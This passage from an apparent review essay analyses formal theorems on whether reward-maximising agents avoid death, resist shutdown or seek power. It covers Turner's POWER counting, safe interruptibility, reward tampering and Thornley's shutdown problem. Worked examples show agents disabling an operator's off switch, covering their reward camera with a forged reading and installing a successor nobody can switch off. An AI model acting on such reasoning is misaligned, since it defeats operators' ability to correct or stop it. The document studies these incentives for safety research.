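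This has a stronger consequence than either set of theorems. A surviving agent can match whatever death offers, so survival is at least as good as death for every utility function. In the example, the assumption amounts to adding a living state whose reward always equals that of the dead state. Death can then tie for best but can never be the only best choice, even at c = 1.

This conclusion does not apply to Theorem 8, because its agent receives a negative reward at every step it is alive, whatever it does and even when idle. Only death stops the losses. Martin and colleagues open their paper with Hume's remark that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation. This can be true for their agent because its goal concerns the rewards it receives. If its goal concerned outcomes in the world, dying would not help, since bad outcomes would happen whether or not it was there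 to observe them.

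## Goals over states, observations and whole histories

Every agent discussed so far has maximised a sum of rewards. A utility function that assigns one number to a complete history is more general, because it lets the value of an event depend on what came before or after it. For example, an agent might value a red light only when a green one preceded it, which no fixed reward for seeing a red light can express. Turner applied the counting argument to goals of this kind and found that the incentive to stay alive can be far stronger than in an MDP or can vanish, depending on which differences between histories affect utility.

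The extension needs little new mathematics, because the argument requires only a finite list of outcomes, a utility for each, and an agent that maximises expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result in this form, where an outcome may be a state, a whole history or the receipt of a physical item. When the outcomes are whole histories, a permutation exchanges their utilities instead of the rewards of states.

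### Flipping pixels

In Turner's example, an agent looks through a webcam at a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels. At each of 50 steps, it chooses one pixel to flip to the other colour. If it chooses the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the images it sees. If it chooses the second pixel instead, it can go on flipping pixels until the end.

Suppose that the utility function depends only on the sequence of images, which Turner calls an observation history. Death leaves one possible sequence. Flipping the second pixel leaves 49 further choices among 10,000 pixels, and each choice shows up in the next image, so the agent can produce 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ different sequences. By the n/(n + 1) count, flipping the second pixel is at least as good as dying for at least

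10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1)

of the permuted utility functions.

The argument also applies when the agent loses only some control. Suppose the first action leaves the agent alive but able to flip only the first two pixels. It can then produce 2⁴⁹ sequences (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴). Turner states that the larger set contains at least 10¹⁸² copies of this smaller one, but he rounds the size of the smaller set down to 10¹⁴. The correct number is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹, though the error makes no practical difference.

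A related phenomenon occurs in computer chess. Programs that assign random values to positions play better when they search more moves ahead, which is known as the Beal effect. A position with many legal moves gives the search more random numbers to choose from, so the best of them tends to be higher. The program therefore tends to choose positions where its pieces can move freely, which is also good strategy in chess.

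To compare observation histories with state rewards, Turner shrinks the image to four pixels. Death still leads to only one possible sequence of images, while flipping the second pixel leads to 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹. He then turns the example into an MDP whose states record the image, the time step and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state forever, so its average reward depends only on that state. Turner counts 16 final states for a living agent, one for each four-pixel image, and concludes that at least 16/17 of the permuted reward functions favour survival.

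This count is twice what it should be. Exactly one pixel changes at each step, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even. If it is even at the start, it must be even after 50 steps, and only eight of the 16 images have an even number of black pixels. The guaranteed share is therefore 8/9.

The correction does not affect Turner's main point that state rewards give a weaker guarantee because all histories with the same final state get the same reward. The resulting incentive is moderate, as he says, only for the small image. With 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, an agent that begins with the second pixel can reach any of about 10¹³³ final images, so nearly all permutations of the state rewards favour survival too.

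### A dead agent that still acts

The incentive disappears when utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. In a version with four pixels and four steps, the agent makes three more choices after its first action, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible action sequences. If the agent is alive, each sequence produces different images. A dead agent in Turner's model still chooses pixels, but its choices do nothing, so all 64 sequences produce the same images. They still count as 64 different action-observation histories because the actions differ, so death leaves the agent with as many possible histories as survival does.

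Each first action therefore leads to 64 histories. One can pair every history that follows death with one that follows the second pixel and swap their utilities. This turns any utility function that strictly favours death into one that strictly favours the second pixel, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equally many of each. Turner concludes that optimal policies for such utility functions will tend to look like "random twitching".

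| What utility depends on | Possibilities after death | Possibilities after flipping the second pixel | Share of each orbit guaranteed to rank survival at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Observation history | 1 | 64 | 64/65 |
| Action-observation history | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |

Ignoring the actions merges the dead agent's 64 histories into one but leaves the living agent's 64 distinct, which creates the strong incentive in the second row. Ignoring everything except the final state also merges the living agent's 64 histories into eight, which weakens the incentive.

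The last two rows are consistent, even though a utility function that ignores actions is also a function of action-observation histories. Such a function gives all 64 of the dead agent's histories the same utility, but most permutations break this equality. They produce functions that depend on what the agent did after it died, such as whether it chose the third pixel twice. The tie holds only when the count includes these functions, and it does not weaken the incentive for goals that ignore actions.

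Some goals that depend on actions are very simple, such as a utility of 1 if the agent takes a particular action at a particular step and 0 otherwise. A goal like this exists for every action, including the fatal one. Turner therefore expects that giving simpler utility functions more weight would change the numbers but not create a general preference for survival.

The same tie can occur with state rewards if the state records enough. For example, a sales chatbot's state might be the full text of the conversation so far. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window, every message leads to a new state, and the tree of possible futures has the same shape from every state. All states then have the same POWER if their rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. An observation history can also behave like an action-observation history if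 each observation includes the agent's previous action.

Turner limits these conclusions to deterministic environments, in which each policy leads to exactly one history and the utilities of any two histories can be swapped. Randomness can prevent this. Suppose the webcam also shows a coloured light, which is equally likely to be orange or purple after the first pixel, and equally likely to be red, green or blue after the second. Each policy that starts with the first pixel spreads its probability over two histories, and each that starts with the second spreads it over three. No permutation turns one kind of policy into the other, so the theorem does not apply.

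### When death ends the history

Turner's dead agent still receives images and chooses pixels, so its situation resembles the death state of Martin and colleagues rather than a missing percept. He does not calculate what happens if the history stops at death, but the answer follows from his counting method.

The result changes if, in the same example with four pixels and four steps, flipping the first pixel at the first step ends the interaction before another image arrives. Death then leaves one finite history, while flipping the second pixel still leaves 64 full-length histories. If permutations can exchange the utilities of finite and full-length histories, survival is at least as good as death for at least 64/65 of every orbit. The two flips no longer tie, even though utility depends on the agent's actions, because a dead agent takes no further actions for the utility function to distinguish.

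The two definitions of death are therefore not equivalent for general utilities, although Theorem 5 proves them equivalent for an agent that sums rewards. Comparing the two environments requires extending the agent's policy to histories that contain death percepts. Martin and colleagues call this extension purely technical because the agent's actions in the death state are inconsequential. That is correct for a sum of rewards, but for a utility function that depends on actions, the death state leads to 64 outcomes and the missing percept to only one.

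The difference grows if the agent can die at any step. Suppose that the first pixel is always fatal and the other three are always safe. If N(k) is the number of possible histories with k steps left, then

N(k) = 1 + 3 × N(k − 1), with N(0) = 1,

because the agent can either die now or choose one of three safe actions and continue. This gives 121 histories for four steps. The agent survives to the end in 81 of them and dies at the first, second, third or fourth step in 1, 3, 9 and 27 of them.

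If all 121 utilities are different, immediate death is best in only 1/121 of the permutations, but dying at some step is best in 40/121, or about a third. This share approaches one third as the number of steps increases. So a strong tendency to avoid immediate death is compatible with a much weaker tendency to avoid death altogether. Most of the deaths come at the last step, when the agent has few options left to lose.

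If the dead agent continues to act, there are 4⁴ = 256 histories, and the agent survives in the same 81. Survival to the end is then best in about 32% of permutations instead of 67%. With 20 steps, that share falls to about 0.3%, but it stays near two thirds if death ends the history. Whether an agent with a random goal will usually survive can therefore depend on how the model records events after death.

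### Utilities for finite histories

Wyeth and Hutter provide a general framework for goals that allows histories to end. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function u, which assigns a number to every finite and infinite history. This function need not be a sum of rewards. For example, u might assign a higher value to a history that ends soon after the agent completes a task than to a long, idle one.

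This framework makes it possible to state when the two definitions of death agree. Let u′ be a utility function for μ′, the environment in which a death percept d replaces the missing percept. Suppose that u′ equals u on every history without d, and that

u′(h, a, d, a₁, d, a₂, d, …) = u(h)

for every fatal action a and all later actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Every policy then has the same expected utility in both environments. The histories in μ′ that continue h with an action and then d have the same total probability as the finite history h, and all of them have utility u(h). Theorem 5 is the special case in which u adds up discounted rewards and d has a reward of zero.

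If u′ depends on what the agent does after death, no choice of u can restore the agreement. Two policies that differ only after death can have different expected utilities in μ′, but they must have the same expected utility when death ends the history.

The condition also has to hold for every fatal action, because Wyeth and Hutter's finite histories contain only complete pairs of actions and percepts. They leave out a fatal action that produces no percept. If two of the four pixels were fatal at the first step, both would lead to the empty history and have the same utility. Utility can depend on when the agent dies and what happened earlier, but not on which action killed it. The histories that Martin and colleagues use may end in an action, so a utility function over those could distinguish the two deaths.

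Adding the same number to the utility of every history, finite or infinite, does not change an agent's choices, whereas adding it to every reward can. Wyeth and Hutter's requirement that utilities be non-negative therefore still allows an agent that prefers death. Suppose life brings a reward of −1/2 at every step and the discount weights sum to one. Adding 1 to the utility of every history makes endless life worth 1/2 and immediate death worth 1, so the agent still chooses to die.

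Wyeth and Hutter's framework does exclude some goals, because it requires u to be continuous. This means that the utility of a history must approach that of an infinite history as the two share a longer and longer beginning. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and receives 1 − 1/t for doing so at step t, with no discounting. It should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal.

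The continuity condition also excludes a goal that gives a utility of 1 to living forever and 0 to every finite history. However long the agent has lived, it can still die and receive 0, so the utilities do not approach 1. A discounted count of the steps survived satisfies the condition.

Reading the missing percept as ignorance instead of death leaves no finite histories to value. Under Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic rule, no utility function can then make the fatal action strictly better than an alternative. The count in the small example can therefore be a tie, a majority of 64/65, or no utility functions that strictly favour the fatal action, depending only on how one interprets the end of the percepts.

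### A random goal for AIXI

Turner suggests that giving AIXI a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function. He bases this on the four-pixel comparison, where the majority in favour of survival is about 10²⁹ to one for observation histories but at most 16 to one for state rewards. Ordinary AIXI cannot be given such a utility function, because it maximises the rewards in its percepts, so the suggestion must concern a modified agent like Wyeth and Hutter's.

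Turner notes that his environments are simpler than AIXI's. They assign ordinary probabilities to the next observation and run for a fixed number of steps, whereas AIXI's candidate environments are semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than one. He expects that someone could extend the theory to semimeasures. Any extension would have to specify what happens to the missing probability, and each of the choices above gives a different count.

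Uncertainty also makes the theorem hard to apply to AIXI. AIXI spreads its belief over many environments, so from its point of view each policy leads to a lottery over histories, even if the true environment is deterministic. The theorem needs permutations that turn the lotteries after one action into lotteries after another, and AIXI's unequal weights on environments give no reason to expect such permutations. Turner and Tadepalli also write that they do not currently see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

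The danger of a random utility function also depends on how one draws it. Turner's ratios come from counting every permutation equally. If utility functions were weighted as in AIXI's prior, the ratio could be much smaller, because specifying one of 10¹⁹⁶ permutations can take about 651 bits. The 10¹⁹⁶ partners of a utility function that favours death could therefore together weigh no more than the function itself. Survival might still be the more common choice under such a prior, but counting permutations does not prove that it is.

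### Goals built from a few features

Designers reward features they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores, rather than choosing a separate number for every state or history. Most permutations of these rewards would assign high and low values to situations without any simple rule. Turner and Tadepalli therefore allow the orbit to include only plausible goals. The argument for an n-to-one majority then works only if, for each plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options, its n permuted partners are also plausible.

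Turner examines the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = α · feat(s).

Here feat(s) lists the features of state s, and α contains one coefficient for each feature. The permutations now exchange the coefficients instead of the rewards of individual states.

Defining reward over features of states, rather than over the states themselves, can strengthen the guarantee. In one of Turner's small environments, the agent can settle in two places on the left or three on the right. Permuting state rewards guarantees only that going right is at least as good for half of each orbit, because the three places contain only one complete copy of the two. Now suppose that reward depends only on the shape drawn on a square. The left has a triangle, the right has a circle and a star, and each side also has a blank square. Going right is then at least as good for two thirds of every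 orbit of the coefficients that reward assigns to the shapes.

The guarantee is weaker for some choices of features. Suppose a goal depends on only two features, one for being alive and one for being dead. Exchanging their coefficients turns a goal that favours life into one that favours death, so as many goals favour death as life. Turner notes that if each state in the same environment had its own reward, the goals favouring survival could outnumber the others by 1,000 to one or more.

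Sometimes every permutation of a reward favours the same choice. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing, while one who explores three more rooms can also finish with a sword, or with both items. They argue that exchanging the coefficients of the key and the sword can turn a player that stays into one that leaves. But if both coefficients are positive, a player that maximises this reward leaves even without the exchange, because having both items is better than having only the key. Every permutation therefore favours leaving.

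In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's two coordinates. Going left can lead to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), while going right can lead to (1, 0) or (1, 1). The agent goes left if both coefficients are negative and right if both are positive, and exchanging the coefficients changes neither choice. The theorem does not apply because no exchange of coordinates turns the options on the left into options on the right.

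Death can produce the same pattern. If the dead state has none of the features that count, its reward is zero whatever the coefficients are. This recovers Martin and colleagues' assumption that death has zero reward, without any missing percepts. Suppose that a living agent can settle in any of nine states, each with a different single feature. Death is best throughout the orbit if all nine coefficients are negative, and survival is best throughout if at least one is positive. Counting permutations therefore gives no information beyond the signs of the coefficients.

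Turner reaches a similar conclusion about the strategy game StarCraft II when the reward is a weighted sum of the resources a player holds at the end. If a resource has a positive weight, the player has a reason to stay alive and gather it. If all the weights are negative, the player should get rid of its resources, after which losing does not matter. Turner assumes a fixed opponent and the game's usual small starting stock of resources. With a much larger stock, a player with negative weights might first have to gain power, either by building infrastructure to spend the resources quickly or by defeating an opponent who could interfere.

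## Death, termination and shutdown as different events

Neither set of theorems includes a person who decides to switch the agent off. Martin and colleagues prove results about actions that end the agent's percepts, and Turner and colleagues about terminal states. To conclude from either that an agent would resist its operators, one has to specify what the switch does to the agent and what the agent would give up to disable it.

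### Four ways to stop

An absorbing state with a fixed reward models some of the events that people call shutdown well and others poorly. The model is exact when the percepts end for good, the agent adds up rewards, and the fixed reward is zero (Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues). But it describes only what the agent receives. Cutting the cable that carries a robot's percepts ends them, even if the robot's motors and program keep running.

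Many learning programs train in episodes, resetting the environment to its starting position after each one. If the agent maximises only the current episode's reward, the end of the episode works like an absorbing state with reward zero. If the agent also counts reward from later episodes, that model is wrong, because the end leads back to the start. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 for each of the first five steps and 0.2 for each step after that, and the agent can end it at any time. All the rewards are positive, so an agent that counts only the current episode never ends it. An agent that maximises its average reward per step across episodes ends each one by the fifth step and averages 1 per step. If it never ended the episode, its long-run average would be 0.2.

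A pause followed by a restart is not absorbing. How much an agent loses from it depends on what counts as a step. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount rate of 0.9, has a future worth 10. If the pause counts as five steps without reward, that value falls to 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing from a pause of any finite length, so Turner and colleagues' corollary about terminal states gives it no reason to avoid one. For a universal agent, a step consists of one action and one percept, so a pause between percepts takes no time. With the same rewards and discount rate, its future is still worth 10 after a pause of a century, unless the world has changed in a way that affects its rewards. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will restart it, the pause lowers that value by 3.

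Destroying the hardware is permanent, so an absorbing state captures part of what happens. But the world keeps changing afterwards, and programs the agent started elsewhere may keep acting in it. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this in its definition of a shutdown problem. In its causal chain, the agent makes a decision, a human reacts, the agent decides whether to obey, and this second decision influences whether shutdown occurs. Shutdown covers the system and any subagents, so if a system obeys by turning itself off but leaves a copy running, shutdown has not occurred. The chain ends in the human's utility, and the agent solves the problem if its expected value is not negative.

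### A switch that someone else holds

Theorem 7 of Martin and colleagues implies that an agent with non-negative rewards will not press its own off switch if pressing it would certainly kill the agent at once and the agent has something to gain by living. The theorem does not establish whether the agent would give up reward to disable a switch that an operator holds.

Suppose that the agent earns 1 for each step of work, with successive rewards weighted 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. After the first step, the operators decide once and for all whether to switch it off, and they do so with probability q. The agent can spend the first step disabling the switch, but then it earns nothing on that step. The two plans are worth

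work: 1 + 9 × (1 − q)

disable the switch: 9.

Disabling the switch is better only if q is greater than 1/9, so the agent leaves the switch alone at q = 5% and disables it at q = 20%. In both cases the agent would refuse to press the switch itself, so Theorem 7 does not distinguish between them.

Tampering may also be risky. If q is 20% and the operators have a chance s of catching the agent and switching it off immediately, disabling the switch is worth 9 × (1 − s) and working is worth 8.2. The agent then leaves the switch alone if s is above about 9%.

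Turner and colleagues' corollary can cover a switch of this kind if the transition rule includes an action that disables it. The reward lost by taking that action then doesn't affect the comparison for an agent that maximises average reward. But for an agent that discounts the future, whether disabling the switch is optimal depends on the probability of shutdown and the amount of reward lost, which can't be determined by counting reward functions.

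### The world after the agent has gone

An agent's utility may also depend on what happens after the agent stops. Suppose a program runs a town's water pump, and its utility is the number of days out of the next hundred on which the pump works. Its expected utility is 90 if it stays on, 97 if the operators replace it with a better program, and 10 if they switch it off and leave the pump unattended.

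This agent prefers replacement to staying on, and prefers staying on to leaving the pump unattended. No single value for shutdown can produce both preferences, because the value would have to be above 90 when the agent is replaced and below 90 when the pump is left unattended. A value of zero would make the agent resist its replacement.

An MDP can represent the difference with two terminal states, but a sum of the agent's rewards cannot, because the agent receives nothing after it stops, whatever happens to the pump. The utility functions over finite histories in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* come closer to representing it. If the agent's last percept shows that a replacement is ready, the utility of that history can include the 97 days expected to follow.

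A goal of this kind can make an agent accept its own shutdown, but the agent may still be unsafe. The pump program might spend its last hours installing a successor that nobody can switch off. It would then satisfy a rule that applied only to the original program, but not the definition in *Human Control*, which includes subagents.

### Interruption during learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied interruption, which is closer to a pause than to death. An operator presses a red button to stop a harmful sequence of actions and lead the agent into a safer situation, and the agent then continues to learn. It may learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods avoid this problem.

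Sarsa and Q-learning, two common methods, both estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of what comes next. For that estimate, Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, whereas Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the agent takes it.

Suppose a fruit-picking robot can go to field A, where picking earns 10, or field B, where it earns 6. On half of its visits to field A, the operator overrides the robot and sends it home with nothing. Sarsa averages the outcomes and values field A at 5, so the robot learns to go to field B, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values field A at 10, because picking is still the best action there, and the robot keeps going to field A. Sarsa also values field A at 10 if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen, rather than the operator's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning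 is already safely interruptible in their sense and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the general idea roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. He treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the wider aim of building an agent that lets people correct their mistakes in designing it.

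The Q-learning robot earns an average reward of 5 in field A, although it could earn 6 in field B. Its behaviour would be optimal in a world without interruptions, so the theorems about optimal agents do not apply to it. The agents in those theorems take the operator's behaviour into account and would choose field B.

Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to ideal, uncomputable agents, but only in deterministic computable environments. Their work concerns interruptions that an agent can experience and learn from. An agent cannot learn from its own permanent shutdown in this way, so if it resists, it does so because it predicts the consequences.

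### An agent outside its environment

AIXI has particular trouble predicting the destruction of its own hardware. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that believes it interacts with its environment from the outside. Nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

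Their paper does not discuss hardware damage, but a small example shows how AIXI could misjudge it. A robot earns 1 for each step on which it pushes a lever. It can also earn 2 once by walking through acid, which ruins its processor so that it never pushes the lever again. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the lever is worth 10 and walking through the acid is worth 2. But AIXI plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. If its model of the world predicts a reward of 1 for every future push, it values the acid plan at 2 + 9 = 11 and prefers it to staying at the lever.

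AIXI can still reach the right decision indirectly. In some of its candidate environments, the percepts stop after the acid, or the reward is then zero whatever the agent does. These environments capture how the damage affects the percepts without describing the damage to the agent. The robot has no experience of its own processor failing, so its choice depends on how much weight these environments already have.

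The most direct fix is an agent that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. It uses a single universal mixture to predict its own actions and its percepts, so the same rules can explain both. A candidate in the mixture could then describe a world in which acid changes what the agent does.

The repair can make learning harder. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's latest action as its next percept. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the true percepts falls to zero as the sequence grows. Under AIXI's ordinary mixture, that probability stays above a fixed positive number. An adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them.

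Solomonoff's normalisation lets the joint mixture learn any deterministic computable environment. Whether this extends to random environments is an open question. Normalisation also removes the missing probability, so a normalised joint AIXI would need an explicit death percept to represent the end of its percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose candidate environments have access to an idealised oracle and can contain agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation. Orseau and Ring went furthest in making the agent part of its environment. Their agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe, so destroying it means changing those bits. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

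### An agent that controls its own reward

However, AIXI can represent the equipment that delivers its reward, because that equipment is part of its environment. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of such equipment.

In one example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed: the reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward becomes 1, it has learned that it can do better by controlling what the camera sees than by improving the world.

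The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses and understands what it could gain or lose by testing them. It also assumes that the agent does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and that it would lose little by running the test. The agent's actions must also be varied enough to make a successful intervention possible, and it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. If it expects them to win, it may run the test and attempt nothing more.

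Under these assumptions, the agent has a reason to act against its operators that neither set of theorems provides. Once it keeps its own reward at 1, its main remaining gain is a lower chance of interference. Ring and Orseau's delusion-box agent was in a similar position. Here too, the conclusion depends on how the maximum reward compares with the value of death.

### When an agent tries to influence the button

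*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) includes a shutdown button in the model from the start. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Its action changes nothing else, so influencing the button costs it nothing. The theorem has six conditions:

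- The agent's preference between two lotteries over histories does not depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a lottery that it likes better.
- It does not mind moving probability between lotteries that it likes equally.
- It looks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would choose there.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, as long as the histories are otherwise the same.

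Such an agent reliably acts to prevent a button press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. For example, suppose staying on is worth 9, shutdown is worth 0, and the agent can lower the chance of a press from 20% to 5%. Doing so raises its expected value from 7.2 to 8.55. If staying on is instead worth −9, leaving the button alone has an expected value of −7.2 and ensuring a press has a value of 0, so the agent causes the press.

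The theorem takes the agent's preference as given. Martin and colleagues derive one for the case where all the rewards have the same sign. The Second Theorem explains why most useful agents will have a preference in one direction or the other. It adds the condition of completeness, which means that an agent that prefers neither of two lotteries must be exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it is indifferent between discovering four facts in a short life and four in a long one. It prefers five facts to four in lives of the same length, so it must prefer five facts in a long life to four in a short one. If each life can contain zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them.

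The Third Theorem covers agents that have to give something up to influence the button. Suppose an agent would rather discover no facts at the first step and 101 at the second than discover 50 at the first and then shut down. It will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. More patient agents will give up more. This fills the gap left by Theorem 7 of Martin and colleagues, though whether a real agent disables its switch still depends on how much it would have to give up.

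A designer could try to make the agent dislike tampering, which would violate the sixth condition. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent trained not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it or build a decoy, and a large enough opportunity might outweigh its dislike. He has since worked on agents with incomplete preferences, which have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a history with five facts to one of equal length with four, but has no preference between a long history and a short one, however many facts each contains. No choice of reward for the dead state can produce this pattern, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

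Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this design sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can get three more steps by pressing a button. An agent designed to be neutral about run length chooses each length half the time. If the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 100, it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. But it arises only when the agent controls how long it runs, so operators who want the longer run could avoid it by setting the length themselves.

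### Requests to shut down

Thorstad also objects that nobody in the First Theorem's setting asks the agent to shut down. A request gives the agent information, since people who ask for a shutdown may have seen a danger. An agent that cares about human preferences may also prefer a history in which it obeys a request over one in which it refuses. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to.

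A shutdown request can change whether an agent prefers to keep running. Suppose that an agent wants to increase human welfare. Continuing to work adds 10 units if all goes well, a catastrophe subtracts 1,000, and shutting down is worth 0. The agent initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, so continuing is worth about 9. It also believes that its operators would request a shutdown in 90% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and in 5% of the others. After a request, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 1.8%, so continuing is worth about −8 and the agent prefers to shut down.

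The same request can have the opposite effect on an agent that cares only about its own future reward. In the earlier example, the agent left the switch alone when it put the chance of the operators using it at 5%. If a request raises that estimate to 50%, disabling the switch becomes the better plan. The effect of a request therefore depends on whether the agent already cares about the harm that worries its operators.

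Defenders of the theorems can reply that the button is meant for cases in which this has gone wrong. Thornley turns to a shutdown button because nobody yet knows how to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall short of that standard and still care enough to avoid a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. This is a fair reply to the claim that catastrophe is likely, but a weaker reason to rely on requests, because an operator may not know in advance whether a given agent cares enough.

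### How much power predicts

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, his random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set and will accept some risk to reach it. For example, if the more powerful position is worth 0.9 to the agent and the less powerful one 0.6, it will accept up to a one in three chance of an outcome worth 0.

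The argument that a surviving agent can match any outcome it could get by dying assumes that survival requires no time or resources. Disabling a switch usually requires some, which makes some lotteries unavailable. The agent then gains some lotteries and loses others, so the set it has after disabling the switch neither contains nor is contained in the set it would have had otherwise.

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the highest expected utility that each of two agents can achieve in each position.

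| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type is, which we cannot infer from our ignorance of the agent's goals.

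The prediction is stronger when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected utility maximiser would value such power highly. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other options, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents do.

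He also considers agents that care about their own actions and might dislike seeking power, much as an agent might dislike tampering with a button. An observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so the general tendency towards power may survive. Designers who have deliberately trained in the dislike do have a reason to expect it.

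### From a disabled switch to catastrophe

Resisting shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad examines an argument by Joe Carlsmith in which some misaligned systems seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity. One objection is that people could switch such systems off. Shutdown avoidance answers this objection by explaining why a system trying to take power would be hard to stop, but it gives no reason to expect a system to seek that much power.

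Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that many agents are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

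Turner and colleagues only conjectured a link between shutdown avoidance and the strongest claim, suggesting that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. One possible argument for this is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, but Thorstad cites Gallow's reply that disempowering people may also close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve its goals, which is as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales as to any other, so appealing to POWER does not by itself support the conjecture.

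The conjecture's restriction to values of γ near 1 matters because the value of removing a small risk of shutdown depends heavily on γ. Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step it survives and has already disabled the main switch, but still faces a 0.1% chance of shutdown at each step from other causes. Removing the remaining risk is worth about a tenth of one step's reward at γ = 0.9, and about 500 steps' reward at γ = 0.999. A patient agent might therefore undertake a large project to remove a small risk that an impatient one would ignore. Whether the project harms people depends on what it involves and on whether anything in the agent's goal counts against that harm.

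*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by Thorstad, also argues that the cases that matter for existential risk are those in which the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with one of those goals has a reason to stop. An agent may also have several goals, and staying on can serve one while harming another. Anyone who predicts that the agent will resist shutdown in these cases has to assume that it gives little weight to human welfare or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

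Tarsney offers a partial defence. He accepts that power need not come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends would each accept any pizza that another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one can have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it. An operator with an off switch and an agent that wants to stay on are in this position. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, so the argument does not require a large majority of goals to lead to power-seeking. He acknowledges that he has not shown that real agents' goals are anything like random.

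## Policies that are trained rather than optimal

Nobody can run AIXI, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues assume an optimal policy. Programs in use get their policies from training, which adjusts a network over many trials and stops when the results are good enough. A trained policy may be far from optimal, and its goal, if it has one, may differ from the reward its designers wrote down.

### Retargetable decision rules

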